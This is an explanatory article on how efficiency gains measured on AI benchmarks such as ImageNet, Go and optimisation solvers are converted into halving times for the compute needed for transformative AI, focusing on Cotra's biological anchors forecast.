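# From benchmark efficiency gains to falling compute requirements for transformative AI

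## What is the inference from benchmark gains to transformative AI?

The computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance falls as researchers find better methods. Researchers can measure this fall on particular tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs or playing a board game. Some forecasters have used the measured rates to estimate how fast the computation needed for transformative AI is falling. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and no such system exists. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Most people call it the biological anchors report because she based her estimates of the computation on the human brain and on evolution.

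The rate matters to both funders and regulators. Cotra told Daniel Filan, in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would put more money into AI risk and could make more specific bets on who would build the technology and how. A government that monitors only training runs above a certain amount of computation has to lower that threshold as methods improve, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such monitoring would probably become infeasible at some point if methods kept improving without slowing.

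### Compute, halving time and effective compute

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a system. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky illustrates training with a program that learns to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. The program is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that start out random. It receives a million labelled pictures, and after each one the training procedure changes the numbers slightly to make a right answer more likely next time. Training takes more FLOP for larger networks and harder tasks.

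Suppose someone wants this program to label 95 photographs in 100 correctly. That score is the performance threshold. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that in 2020 the most efficient known method of training a program to the threshold took 10^18 FLOP, and that by 2022 researchers had found one that took half as many. The compute requirement for 95 per cent has then halved in two years, which is its halving time. The reduction comes from algorithmic progress, which here means a better arrangement of the network, a better schedule for adjusting its numbers or, in studies that count data as part of the method, better pictures. Cheaper chips lower the price of a FLOP but don't change the number required.

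A developer in 2022 could also still spend the full 10^18 FLOP and get a program that beats 95 per cent. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a reference year, so with 2020 as the reference, this developer has 2 × 10^18 FLOP of effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes algorithmic progress both ways, as less compute for a fixed capability or as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. Forecasts of a falling compute requirement hold the capability fixed.

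In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), who worked at OpenAI, estimated the growth in effective compute for the largest AI experiments. These experiments used about 300,000 times as many FLOP in 2018 as in 2012. Hernandez and Brown multiplied that figure by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured on image classification over the same years, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of the paper. It applied a gain measured on image classification to other kinds of systems, including language models and systems that play Go and the video game Dota. In their judgement, 25 was probably too low for those systems. Forecasters who use efficiency gains in image classification to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI make the same kind of extrapolation,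 but a much larger one.

### The biological anchors framework

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so Cotra first had to specify something a developer could train. She told Filan that she pictured the effect as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy, she chose a "transformative model", a single trained model general enough that many copies, used everywhere, would bring about that change. She granted that transformative AI might come sooner, for example through a collection of specialised systems, or later, if developers had the computing power but lacked suitable data and training environments.

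The forecast then splits into two questions, according to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. The first is how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The second is when a developer could afford the FLOP that the training requires by that year.

To estimate the 2020 requirement, Cotra used the brain as a guide. Her central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation to run, since human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then estimated how much experience a network of that size would have to learn from. The main uncertainty is how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. A language model gets feedback on each predicted word almost at once, whereas some of the skills behind scientific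 research might take years to show a result. Her medians ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long that delay is. Other biological comparisons gave more extreme values. An estimate based on the computation of one brain growing to adulthood came to about 10^28 FLOP after adjustments, and one based on all nervous systems over the course of evolution came to about 10^41. She weighted the estimates and combined them into one probability distribution. For comparison, training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

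Nobody could afford such a training run in 2020. Karnofsky estimated that, as of 2021, it would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world, to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes days to months of thinking. The forecast therefore depends on trends that close the gap between the cost of training and what developers can spend. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached one per cent of the output of the largest economy. Algorithmic progress also narrows the gap by reducing the amount of computation required. Under these assumptions, the median year in which a developer could afford the training was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 for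 her estimate of when transformative AI would arrive.

### From the benchmark's halving time to the forecast's

If a compute requirement falls at a steady rate, its course after 2020 follows from two numbers:

R(t) = R(2020) × 2^(−(t−2020)/h)

Here R(t) is the compute requirement in year t, and h is the halving time in years. When h years have passed, the exponent is −1 and the requirement is half of what it was. With a requirement of 10^34 FLOP in 2020 and a halving time of two years, for instance, there are five halvings by 2030, and the requirement is down 32-fold to about 3 × 10^32. (Cotra also set a limit on the total fall, which the formula leaves out.)

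The brain comparison gives the compute requirement for only one year, R(2020), so it can't supply h. A forecaster has to estimate h from the record of AI research, which consists of tasks that researchers have already trained systems to do.

Finding the halving time h for a benchmark is simple in principle. Researchers train an old method and a new one to the same score and count the FLOP each used. Two measurements from different years determine h, and further ones show whether the rate is steady. No such measurement exists for transformative AI, because nobody has trained a system to that level. The formula requires the halving time for transformative AI, but forecasters have only halving times for tasks such as image classification or Go. Cotra acknowledged this difficulty in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints. She wrote that researchers could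 not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, so any reduction would have to come through proxies, such as improvements to image classifiers or language models that happened to help with a transformative model as well.

The inference starts from the finding that the compute required for some benchmark has been halving every so many months. It concludes that the compute required for transformative AI is falling, and will keep falling, at the same rate. Four conditions have to hold for the conclusion to follow.

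1. The target stays fixed. Some level of performance has to count as transformative in 2020 and still count in 2040. A benchmark meets this condition by design, since 95 photographs in 100 is the same score in any year. Transformative AI has a definition in terms of its effects, and the model that would produce those effects may not be the same from one decade to the next.
2. Gains transfer between tasks. A method that halves the compute for labelling photographs has to do about as much for whatever a transformative model must learn. Hernandez and Brown regarded the extent of such transfer as an open question.
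3. Gains hold at larger scale. The largest training runs so far have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The middle one of Cotra's estimates from neural networks is about 3 × 10^34, some 300 million times more. An efficiency gain has to survive that distance.
4. The trend continues. Researchers have to keep finding improvements at the old pace for decades, even if they have already made the easy ones.

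Extrapolating any trend assumes that it will continue, and Cotra made the same assumption about chip prices and budgets. The conditions about the target, transfer and scale are specific to the step from a benchmark to transformative AI. They are worth testing one at a time because each can fail without the others, with different consequences.

If efficiency gains transferred poorly, the compute needed for transformative AI would still have a halving time, but the benchmark would give the wrong one. The true halving time would be longer if researchers had found more savings on the benchmark than on the skills a transformative model needs, and shorter if they had found fewer. Measuring gains at a smaller scale can also cause errors in either direction. Suppose a new method reduces the compute for a job from C FLOP to C^0.9 FLOP. It saves a factor of 100 on a job of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of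 1,000 on a job of 10^30, so an experiment at the smaller size would understate its value at the larger. A method that helps only small networks would cause the opposite error.

A forecaster who has such doubts can use judgement to lengthen or shorten the measured halving time before using it, which Cotra called shading. This is a reasonable response to doubts about transfer and scale if there is some evidence about which way to adjust. It helps much less if the target itself moves, because R(t) would then change with the world as well as with improvements in methods, and a benchmark with a fixed score doesn't measure changes in the world.

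### What ten years of halving amount to

Estimates of R(2020) differ by many powers of ten, but the choice of h also matters over a decade. Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time of 16 months on image classification, while Cotra adopted a range of two to three years, the middle of which is 30 months. Over 120 months, a 16-month halving time gives 7.5 halvings, which reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 181. A 30-month halving time gives four halvings, which reduce it by a factor of 2^4, or 16.

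| Years after 2020 | Fall in requirement, 16-month halving | Fall in requirement, 30-month halving | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13-fold | 4-fold | 3 |
| 10 | 181-fold | 16-fold | 11 |
| 20 | 32,768-fold | 256-fold | 128 |

A requirement of 10^34 FLOP in 2020 would fall to about 5.5 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030 under the shorter halving time and about 6.3 × 10^32 FLOP under the longer one.

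The halving time affects the forecast year less than the table might suggest, because prices and budgets are changing too. Under Cotra's assumptions about prices and budgets, without their upper limits, the compute a developer can afford doubles about 0.9 times a year. A 16-month halving time adds 0.75 halvings of the requirement per year, and a 30-month one adds 0.4. If the requirement starts out a billion times larger than what a developer can afford (about 30 doublings), the gap closes in roughly 18 years with the 16-month halving time and 23 with the 30-month one. That five-year difference is modest compared with the uncertainty about R(2020), where Cotra told Filan that her distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. But an error in h shifts all her scenarios in the same direction, so spreading weight across many anchors doesn't cancel it.

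Most recent estimates of algorithmic progress are faster than either of these rates. They are usually given as a yearly factor g, which corresponds to a halving time of 12/log₂(g) months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times per year, which gives halving times from 12 months down to less than 5. The estimates in *The Closing Window* run from 3 to 60 times per year, or from about seven and a half months down to two. Even 3 times per year would cut a compute requirement about 59,000-fold in a decade if it lasted. Like the earlier rates, these describe capabilities that existing systems have already reached, and a forecaster who uses one of them as h for transformative AI depends on the same four conditions.

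## How is an efficiency gain on a single benchmark measured?

The best-known measurement of a benchmark's halving time uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown calculated how much less computation later networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Other researchers have looked for similar trends in games, mathematical optimisation and a larger sample of image classifiers. The halving times they found range from weeks to years.

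### Training later networks to AlexNet's score

A classifier's top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right label is among its five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown measured AlexNet's top-5 accuracy as 79.1 per cent and used that as their performance threshold. AlexNet was also their reference algorithm, the older method against which they measured every gain.

They then trained open-source versions of later networks from scratch, mostly with the recommended settings, and noted when each one reached 79.1 per cent. To calculate the compute used, they multiplied three numbers: the operations needed to process one photograph, the number of photographs in the training set (1.28 million), and the number of passes through the set needed to reach the threshold. AlexNet needed 90 passes, while EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed four. They also multiplied by three, because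 working out how to adjust the network after each answer takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer.

AlexNet: 0.77 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 0.39 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 4 ≈ 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP

The first total is 44 times the second. Four other networks held the record for lowest compute in the years between.

| Network | Date | FLOP to reach 79.1% | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from cheaper passes | Total gain |
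|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The trend uses only these record-setters. Most of the other networks Hernandez and Brown tested also took less compute than AlexNet to match its performance, but they didn't beat the record at the time. Two took more, including VGG-11, which needed 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

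A 44-fold fall is log₂(44), or 5.46, halvings. Over the 84 months from June 2012 to May 2019, that is one halving every 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six records gives just under 16 months, the figure Hernandez and Brown report. The pace was uneven. The compute requirement halved about every 13 months up to GoogLeNet and about every 23 months from there to MobileNet, and then ShuffleNet nearly halved it again in under three months.

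The 44-fold gain also depends on how the comparison is run. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes. If its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. The training schedule mattered more. Under the standard schedule, the size of the adjustments falls tenfold after every 30 passes, and many of the later networks crossed the threshold on pass 31, just after the first drop. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline, the measured efficiency often rose two- to four-fold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. Only AlexNet had been heavily optimised to reach AlexNet's score, while the later networks were designed to do well at the end of training, so more tuning could only have raised the measured gain. However, the count covers only the final training run, so it leaves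 out the computation for the automated search that partly produced EfficientNet's design.

### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of comparison for translation and for two games, but with only two systems at a time.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Interval | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 3 years | 61-fold | 6 months |
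| The same, at a higher score | GNMT | Transformer | 1 year | 9-fold | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 1 year | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 2 months | 5-fold | 25 days |

The Go figure combines two estimates. AlphaZero's full training run used about 4.4 times fewer FLOP than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero's performance after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Multiplying 4.4 by 700/390 gives about 8.

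All of these halving times are much shorter than the one for ImageNet, but the two for games are weak evidence of a trend. A single pair of systems can't show whether the rate is steady, and when the two are only months apart, small uncertainties about dates can greatly change the halving time. The Dota systems are two months apart in the paper but three months apart on OpenAI's web page about the same results, and using three months would lengthen the halving time from 25 days to about 39. If a five-fold gain did recur every two months, it would cut the compute requirement more than 15,000-fold in a year.

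The first system of such a pair is also likely to use more compute than necessary. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks, and it used some of its compute to adapt. The rerun trained from scratch on the final version. According to OpenAI, a new capability generally takes a lot of compute the first time, and refined versions then need much less, so a comparison made soon after the first success captures the period when compute requirements fall fastest. Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota rates reflect one research group's work over a short period and belong to a different regime from the rates for images and translation. They still saw the games as evidence of fast progress. Even if efficiency on Go improved only another three-fold over the next five years, its average rate would exceed the rate for images.

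### Holding game strength fixed

Image classifiers can be tested on the same photographs every year, but a game-playing program's strength can only be measured by its results against opponents. Two programs are equally strong if each wins half of their games against each other. More often, people compare Elo ratings, which are calculated from a player's results against rated opponents. A 100-point lead means winning roughly 64 games in 100. To measure an efficiency gain at fixed strength, researchers give the older program more computation until it plays as well as the newer one.

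That computation can be used in training, as in the AlphaZero comparison, or during play. Conventional chess programs use it during play to search through possible continuations, and a faster computer lets them search further. A post on the internet forum LessWrong, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested this with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, so the computation required halved five times in eight years, or about once every 19 months. This is a clean measurement at fixed playing strength, but it covers only the computation used during play, and a forecast of training requirements needs measurements of training computation.

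Older records of game programs are harder to use. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) collected evidence on game playing, logical satisfiability problems, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, where stones measure the head start given to the weaker player. In both games hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the improvement, though the chess estimates were very noisy.

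These are gains in strength per year, usually on whatever hardware people had at the time. Converting them into a compute requirement for fixed strength depends on how many points a doubling of speed adds, and Grace's sources give different values. Suppose software accounts for 25 of the 50 points gained per year in chess. In experiments from the 1970s, one more level of search, which took about a sixfold increase in speed, added about 200 points to programs of middling strength. That is 77 points per doubling, which implies that the compute requirement halves about every three years. A change of computers at a Swedish rating list in 2008 suggests that doubling processor speed added at most 30 points, which implies a halving time of 14 months or less. In Go, too, each further doubling of computation added fewer points than the one before.

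In some of the other domains, the task kept changing. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set each record had also risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990. Grace wanted to know how many digits people could factor in a fixed time, and the records don't include that.

She also warned that people tend to report on problems where progress is fast, so readers should treat many of the estimates as optimistic. Her figures for satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, support the warning. In regular competitions, performance improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year, and even at 15 per cent, performance takes five years to double. Surveys that chose their problems retrospectively showed much faster progress.

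*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, to computing power. These shares can't be used as a halving time because they don't show how much compute would now be needed to match earlier performance.

### Two decades of optimisation software

The longest series that Hernandez and Brown cite comes from mathematical optimisation. A linear program is a problem of choosing the best quantities under a list of constraints, such as finding the cheapest set of shipments that meets every order. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must also be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. Companies sell software for both, and a researcher can run old and new releases on the same computer to separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware.

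Hernandez and Brown plot the speed of mixed-integer programming solvers, though they introduce the series as one for linear programming. In their data, speed doubles every 13 months for about two decades, a gain of some 500,000-fold. The data come from Bixby (2012), *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*. Bixby ran twelve releases of the solver CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds for each. He compared each release with the one before it on the problems that at least one of the two could solve, then multiplied the average speedups together to get 29,000. Later releases of another solver, Gurobi, multiplied this by a further 16.2. Bixby ran the company that sells Gurobi, and Hernandez and Brown point out that he had a reason to want a large number.

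Chaining the speedups greatly affects his result. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that compared the first and last of those CPLEX releases directly on 1,734 problems and found a speedup of 67.9. Over 16 years, that implies a halving time of 32 months, compared with 13 months for the chained speedup of 29,000. Much of the difference probably comes from problems that the old release could not finish. It solved only 15 per cent within the time limit, while the new release solved 67 per cent. The direct comparison understates the speedup because a problem that would have taken the old release a century is counted as taking 30,000 seconds, the time limit. Chaining avoids some of this, but each link in the chain uses a different set of problems, so there may be no single problem that the last release solves 29,000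 times faster than the first.

Koch and colleagues also made their own comparison of the best programs of 2020 with those of about 2001. Algorithms had become about 50 times faster on mixed-integer problems and nine times faster on linear ones, which implies halving times of roughly 40 months and six years. They consider these figures serious underestimates, because the old programs could not solve many problems that new ones solve in seconds. They add that an investigator free to choose the problems and the time limit can obtain any speedup.

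For linear programs proper, extrapolating the recent trend in solver speed would have been badly wrong in both 1988 and 2004. Specialists in the 1980s thought the methods had matured, but between 1988 and 2004 they became about 3,300 times faster, with solution times halving every 16 months. Bixby reports essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms from 2004 to the time of his article.

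### Why the choice of threshold changes the answer

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, each method has a learning curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The newer method's curve starts rising at lower compute and levels off higher. A performance threshold is a horizontal line across the graph, and the efficiency gain is the distance along that line between the two curves. Since the curves have different shapes, the distance depends on how high the line is. The numbers below are invented, and the newer method appears four years after the older one.

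| Threshold | Compute, older method | Compute, newer method | Gain | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 2-fold | 48 months |
| 75% | 100 | 10 | 10-fold | 14 months |
| 80% | 2,000 | 20 | 100-fold | 7 months |
| 85% | never reaches it | 50 | undefined | undefined |

Real curves can even cross. GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1 per cent with about half the compute that ResNet-50, published the following year, needed. But in Hernandez and Brown's training runs, GoogLeNet ended at 88.0 per cent and ResNet-50 at 92.8. ResNet-50 therefore looks like a step backwards when the threshold is 79.1 per cent, even though it is the only one of the two to reach 92 per cent. Gains that appear only at larger amounts of compute matter a great deal for extrapolation to much bigger systems.

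Hernandez and Brown were concerned about their choice of threshold, so they repeated the measurement at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9 per cent. They found a ten-fold gain in about four years and a halving time of 17 months, close to their first result. But this check is weak because it compares only two networks, and OpenAI's listed compute figures for them differ by a factor of about 23, not ten.

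A measurement that starts from AlexNet also leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, and scaling up an earlier method to match it might have taken enormous amounts of compute. Hernandez and Brown give the example of Go, where scaling up an earlier game-playing network to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They conclude that the 44-fold figure may strongly underestimate algorithmic progress in image classification.

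### An estimate without a single threshold

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to avoid choosing a threshold by using the whole range of published results. They collected 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, with each paper's reported accuracy and an estimate of the compute used to reach it. They left out re-implementations of older networks and networks found by automated search. The second rule would exclude EfficientNet, the last record in the earlier series.

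Their statistical model concerns top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the first guess is right. Apart from random error, it has the form

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

where P is the accuracy and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute depends on the year and on the training compute:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

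D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that one year of better methods raises C by α_year = 0.159, and that multiplying training compute by e, about 2.72, raises C by α_compute = 0.154. A year of progress therefore has the same effect on C as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, so effective compute doubles roughly every eight months. When they repeated the estimate on many resampled versions of the data, the mean doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The yearly gain in effective data was small, and they could not distinguish it from zero.

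The central estimate is a little over half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, although the interval easily includes 16. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference. The main one is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold. Early methods can reach it with somewhat more compute, so later methods look only moderately better, but no realistic amount of compute would bring an early method to the accuracy of recent ones. The halving time they calculated falls as the threshold rises, from 7.7 months at 60 per cent top-1 accuracy to 6.7 at 80 per cent, 5.4 at 84 per cent and 0.67 at 88 per cent.

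The direction of the effect is clear, but these numbers don't explain the gap between nine months and 16. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at about 63 per cent. If a low threshold were the main reason for the slower estimate, their own halving time near that level should be close to 16 months, but it is less than eight. Most of the tenfold spread also comes from the final step to 88 per cent, which is about the accuracy of the best classifiers in their sample, so the model has few data points there. The different samples may explain more of the gap. Hernandez and Brown compared modern re-implementations, and their version of AlexNet probably had a better starting point than the original, which would make the measured gain smaller.

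The second reason is that better software libraries let the same chips do more work. Erdil and Besiroglu think their approach captures some of this gain and that re-implementations hide it. This reason seems weaker because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library doesn't by itself change how many operations a network needs.

The data are too sparse to show whether progress sped up or slowed down. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a constant rate in their model, and they caution that their result is not evidence that the rate was constant.

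### Later updates

In 2020 OpenAI announced that it would publicly track efficiency records, starting with ImageNet and translation, and invited other researchers to submit theirs. The last ImageNet entry in its table is EfficientNet's, from May 2019. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still repeats the 44-fold fall and the 16-month halving time. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes its rate for computer vision from Erdil and Besiroglu. It gives the rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is equivalent to their nine-month halving time. Both ImageNet halving times describe image classification in the 2010s and early 2020s, and anyone who uses them today assumes that the rate has held since.

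For games, the Stockfish comparison extends to 2021, but AI Impacts, a research group that summarizes Grace's results online, has not updated them for developments since 2013. Some later work on games measures experience instead of computation. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Dorner found in 2021 that the practice needed to reach a fixed score on Atari games and simulated movement tasks had halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the threshold. These figures don't extend the series of compute measurements, because a program can learn from less practice and still use more FLOP if it does more computation per piece of experience. More recent measurements of compute at fixed performance mostly concern language models or, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a capability score that combines many benchmarks.

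## How did the biological anchors report turn those gains into a halving time?

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time on ImageNet, decided that progress towards a transformative model would be slower, and chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years by judgement. In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, she gives three arguments for a longer halving time, each of which can be tested to some extent.

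### The evidence she started from

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study. She took two halving times from it, 16 months for matching AlexNet and 13 months for the optimisation software they included for comparison. Hernandez and Brown also reported much shorter halving times, six months for translation and four for Go, but she doesn't use them in her argument in the passage.

Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Grace's 2013 report. She chose not to examine it in detail because Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom, and it mostly covered tasks outside machine learning. Its results were also hard to restate as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed task. For example, the AI Impacts summary describes progress in several kinds of machine learning as gains in percentage accuracy, which don't translate directly into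 a halving time.

Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, one of two technical advisers whose discussions with Cotra had led to the report. Christiano knew Grace's results and thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months, a similar but slightly slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's. The passage doesn't explain how he converted the results into halving times. His range fits chess reasonably well, since Grace's figures there imply halving times from 14 months or less to about three years, but it doesn't fit the satisfiability competitions. If the yearly gains in performance in those competitions were gains in speed, the compute required took about five years or more to halve. Giving the competitions much weight would extend the slow end of the range well past 36 months.

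### The halving times she assumed

Cotra treated these figures as starting points and lengthened them. She gave each biological anchor its own halving time and its own limit on total improvement after 2020. The three neural-network anchors differ in the delay before the model gets useful feedback. Epoch AI puts the upper ends of these delays at 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), a million seconds (12 days) and a billion seconds (32 years), measured at the pace of human thought. The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation per second as those networks but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

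| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest total fall | Median requirement, 2100 (FLOP) | Year of reaching the limit at a constant rate from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10^26 | 2043 |
| Short delay | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 3 × 10^29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^30 | 2050 |
| Medium delay | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^31 | 2040 |
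| Long delay | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 10^34 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10^36 | 2053 |

The final column is calculated from the halving times and limits, and the other figures are Cotra's. In one row, the fall from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 is about 33-fold, but the limit for that anchor is 100-fold. Rounding probably explains the mismatch, since Epoch AI gives the 2020 median for the same anchor as about 10^32.

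Epoch AI summarises the halving times as roughly two to three years, which covers every anchor except the lifetime one. The weighted average is about 28 months, using the anchor weights that Epoch AI lists. Cotra's halving times are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the 16 months measured on ImageNet, but all except the lifetime value fall within Christiano's range.

Cotra's three arguments for a longer halving time apply to any transformative model, so they don't explain why the anchors differ. She told Filan that if an anchor implies a low requirement today, she assumed current methods were already close to the best possible and had less room to improve.

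The limits are the weakest part of the conversion. On a logarithmic scale, the requirement follows an S-shaped curve, which falls at a roughly steady rate and then flattens as it nears the limit. Cotra told Filan that she chose the limits with "basically nothing to go on". She thought they mattered less than the rates because they would take effect only after about 2060. That seems inconsistent with the table. For the medium-delay anchor, halving every two years from 2020 would reduce the requirement about 33,000-fold by 2050, but the limit allows only a 1,000-fold reduction. The limits therefore slow the fall in the requirement before the forecast's median year.

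For some computing problems, mathematicians can prove how much improvement is possible. Cotra's example was sorting a list of N items. Researchers proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as N log N and found methods that achieve this, so further improvements can only reduce the constant factor. When she spoke to Filan, Open Philanthropy was funding a researcher to collect histories of this kind. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for training a transformative model.

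### Researchers can optimise benchmarks directly

Cotra's first argument for lengthening the halving time was that both of her sources concern narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work directly to improve. They can't do this for a transformative model, because none exists. If this direct work produced much of the measured gain, the compute required for a transformative model should be falling more slowly.

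This is a good objection to the 13-month figure for optimisation software, because companies compete to solve the same kinds of problems faster, but it is a weaker objection to the ImageNet figure. The designers of later networks wanted high accuracy at the end of training, and in some cases a network that took little compute to run, rather than a way to reach AlexNet's 79.1 per cent with less training compute. The saving at that level was largely a by-product. Researchers did compete on ImageNet accuracy, though, so some of their methods may suit its photographs better than other tasks.

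Someone could test this by training AlexNet and EfficientNet on images that nobody had used when designing either network. If EfficientNet still needed about 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, direct optimisation would be a poor reason to lengthen the halving time. If the gain fell to ten-fold, the halving time over the same seven years would be about 25 months, and direct optimisation alone would justify Cotra's two-year value. Comparing popular benchmarks with neglected ones would also help, if researchers chose the benchmarks before knowing how fast progress on them had been.

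Direct optimisation of benchmarks is also a better reason to expect slow progress in the 2020s than in the 2040s. Under Cotra's assumptions about budgets, developers would eventually spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single training run, which would give them a strong reason to work directly on making general models cheaper to train. But Cotra didn't vary her adjustment by decade.

### A transformative model improves only through proxies

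Cotra's second argument was that progress towards a transformative model has to come through proxies such as image classifiers. What matters is how much of the work on those proxies carries over. Let τ be the number of times the requirement for a transformative model halves for each halving on the benchmark. Then

h_T = h_B / τ

where h_B is the halving time on the benchmark and h_T is the halving time for a transformative model. With h_B at 16 months, a two-year h_T means that τ is 0.67. Three years corresponds to 0.44 and three and a half years to 0.38. If this had been Cotra's only reason for the adjustment, she would in effect have assumed that between two-fifths and two-thirds of the progress on ImageNet, measured in halvings, carries over to a transformative model.

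Although progress comes through proxies, τ isn't necessarily below one. A new method may save little on an easy task and much more on a hard one, as Erdil and Besiroglu's shorter halving times at higher accuracies suggest. Similarly, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs, an older type of language network, with Transformers, the type used in most current language models, depended on the amount of training compute. It also reports that progress for small models had been much slower than researchers had assumed. A forecaster who measured only small models would have underestimated the gain for large ones.

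A forecaster who lengthens the halving time once for each of Cotra's two worries may count the same problem twice. For example, a trick that works only on ImageNet photographs makes progress on the benchmark look faster, which is her worry about direct optimisation, and does nothing for a transformative model, which is her worry about proxies. Measuring how much compute new methods save on tasks they weren't designed for would capture both effects.

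### Several sub-problems may have to improve separately

Cotra's remaining argument was that halving the compute for a transformative model might require progress on several partly independent sub-problems, such as vision, language and motor control. If training consists of separate parts, the total compute is the sum of what the parts need, and rapid progress on one part can't make up for slow progress on another.

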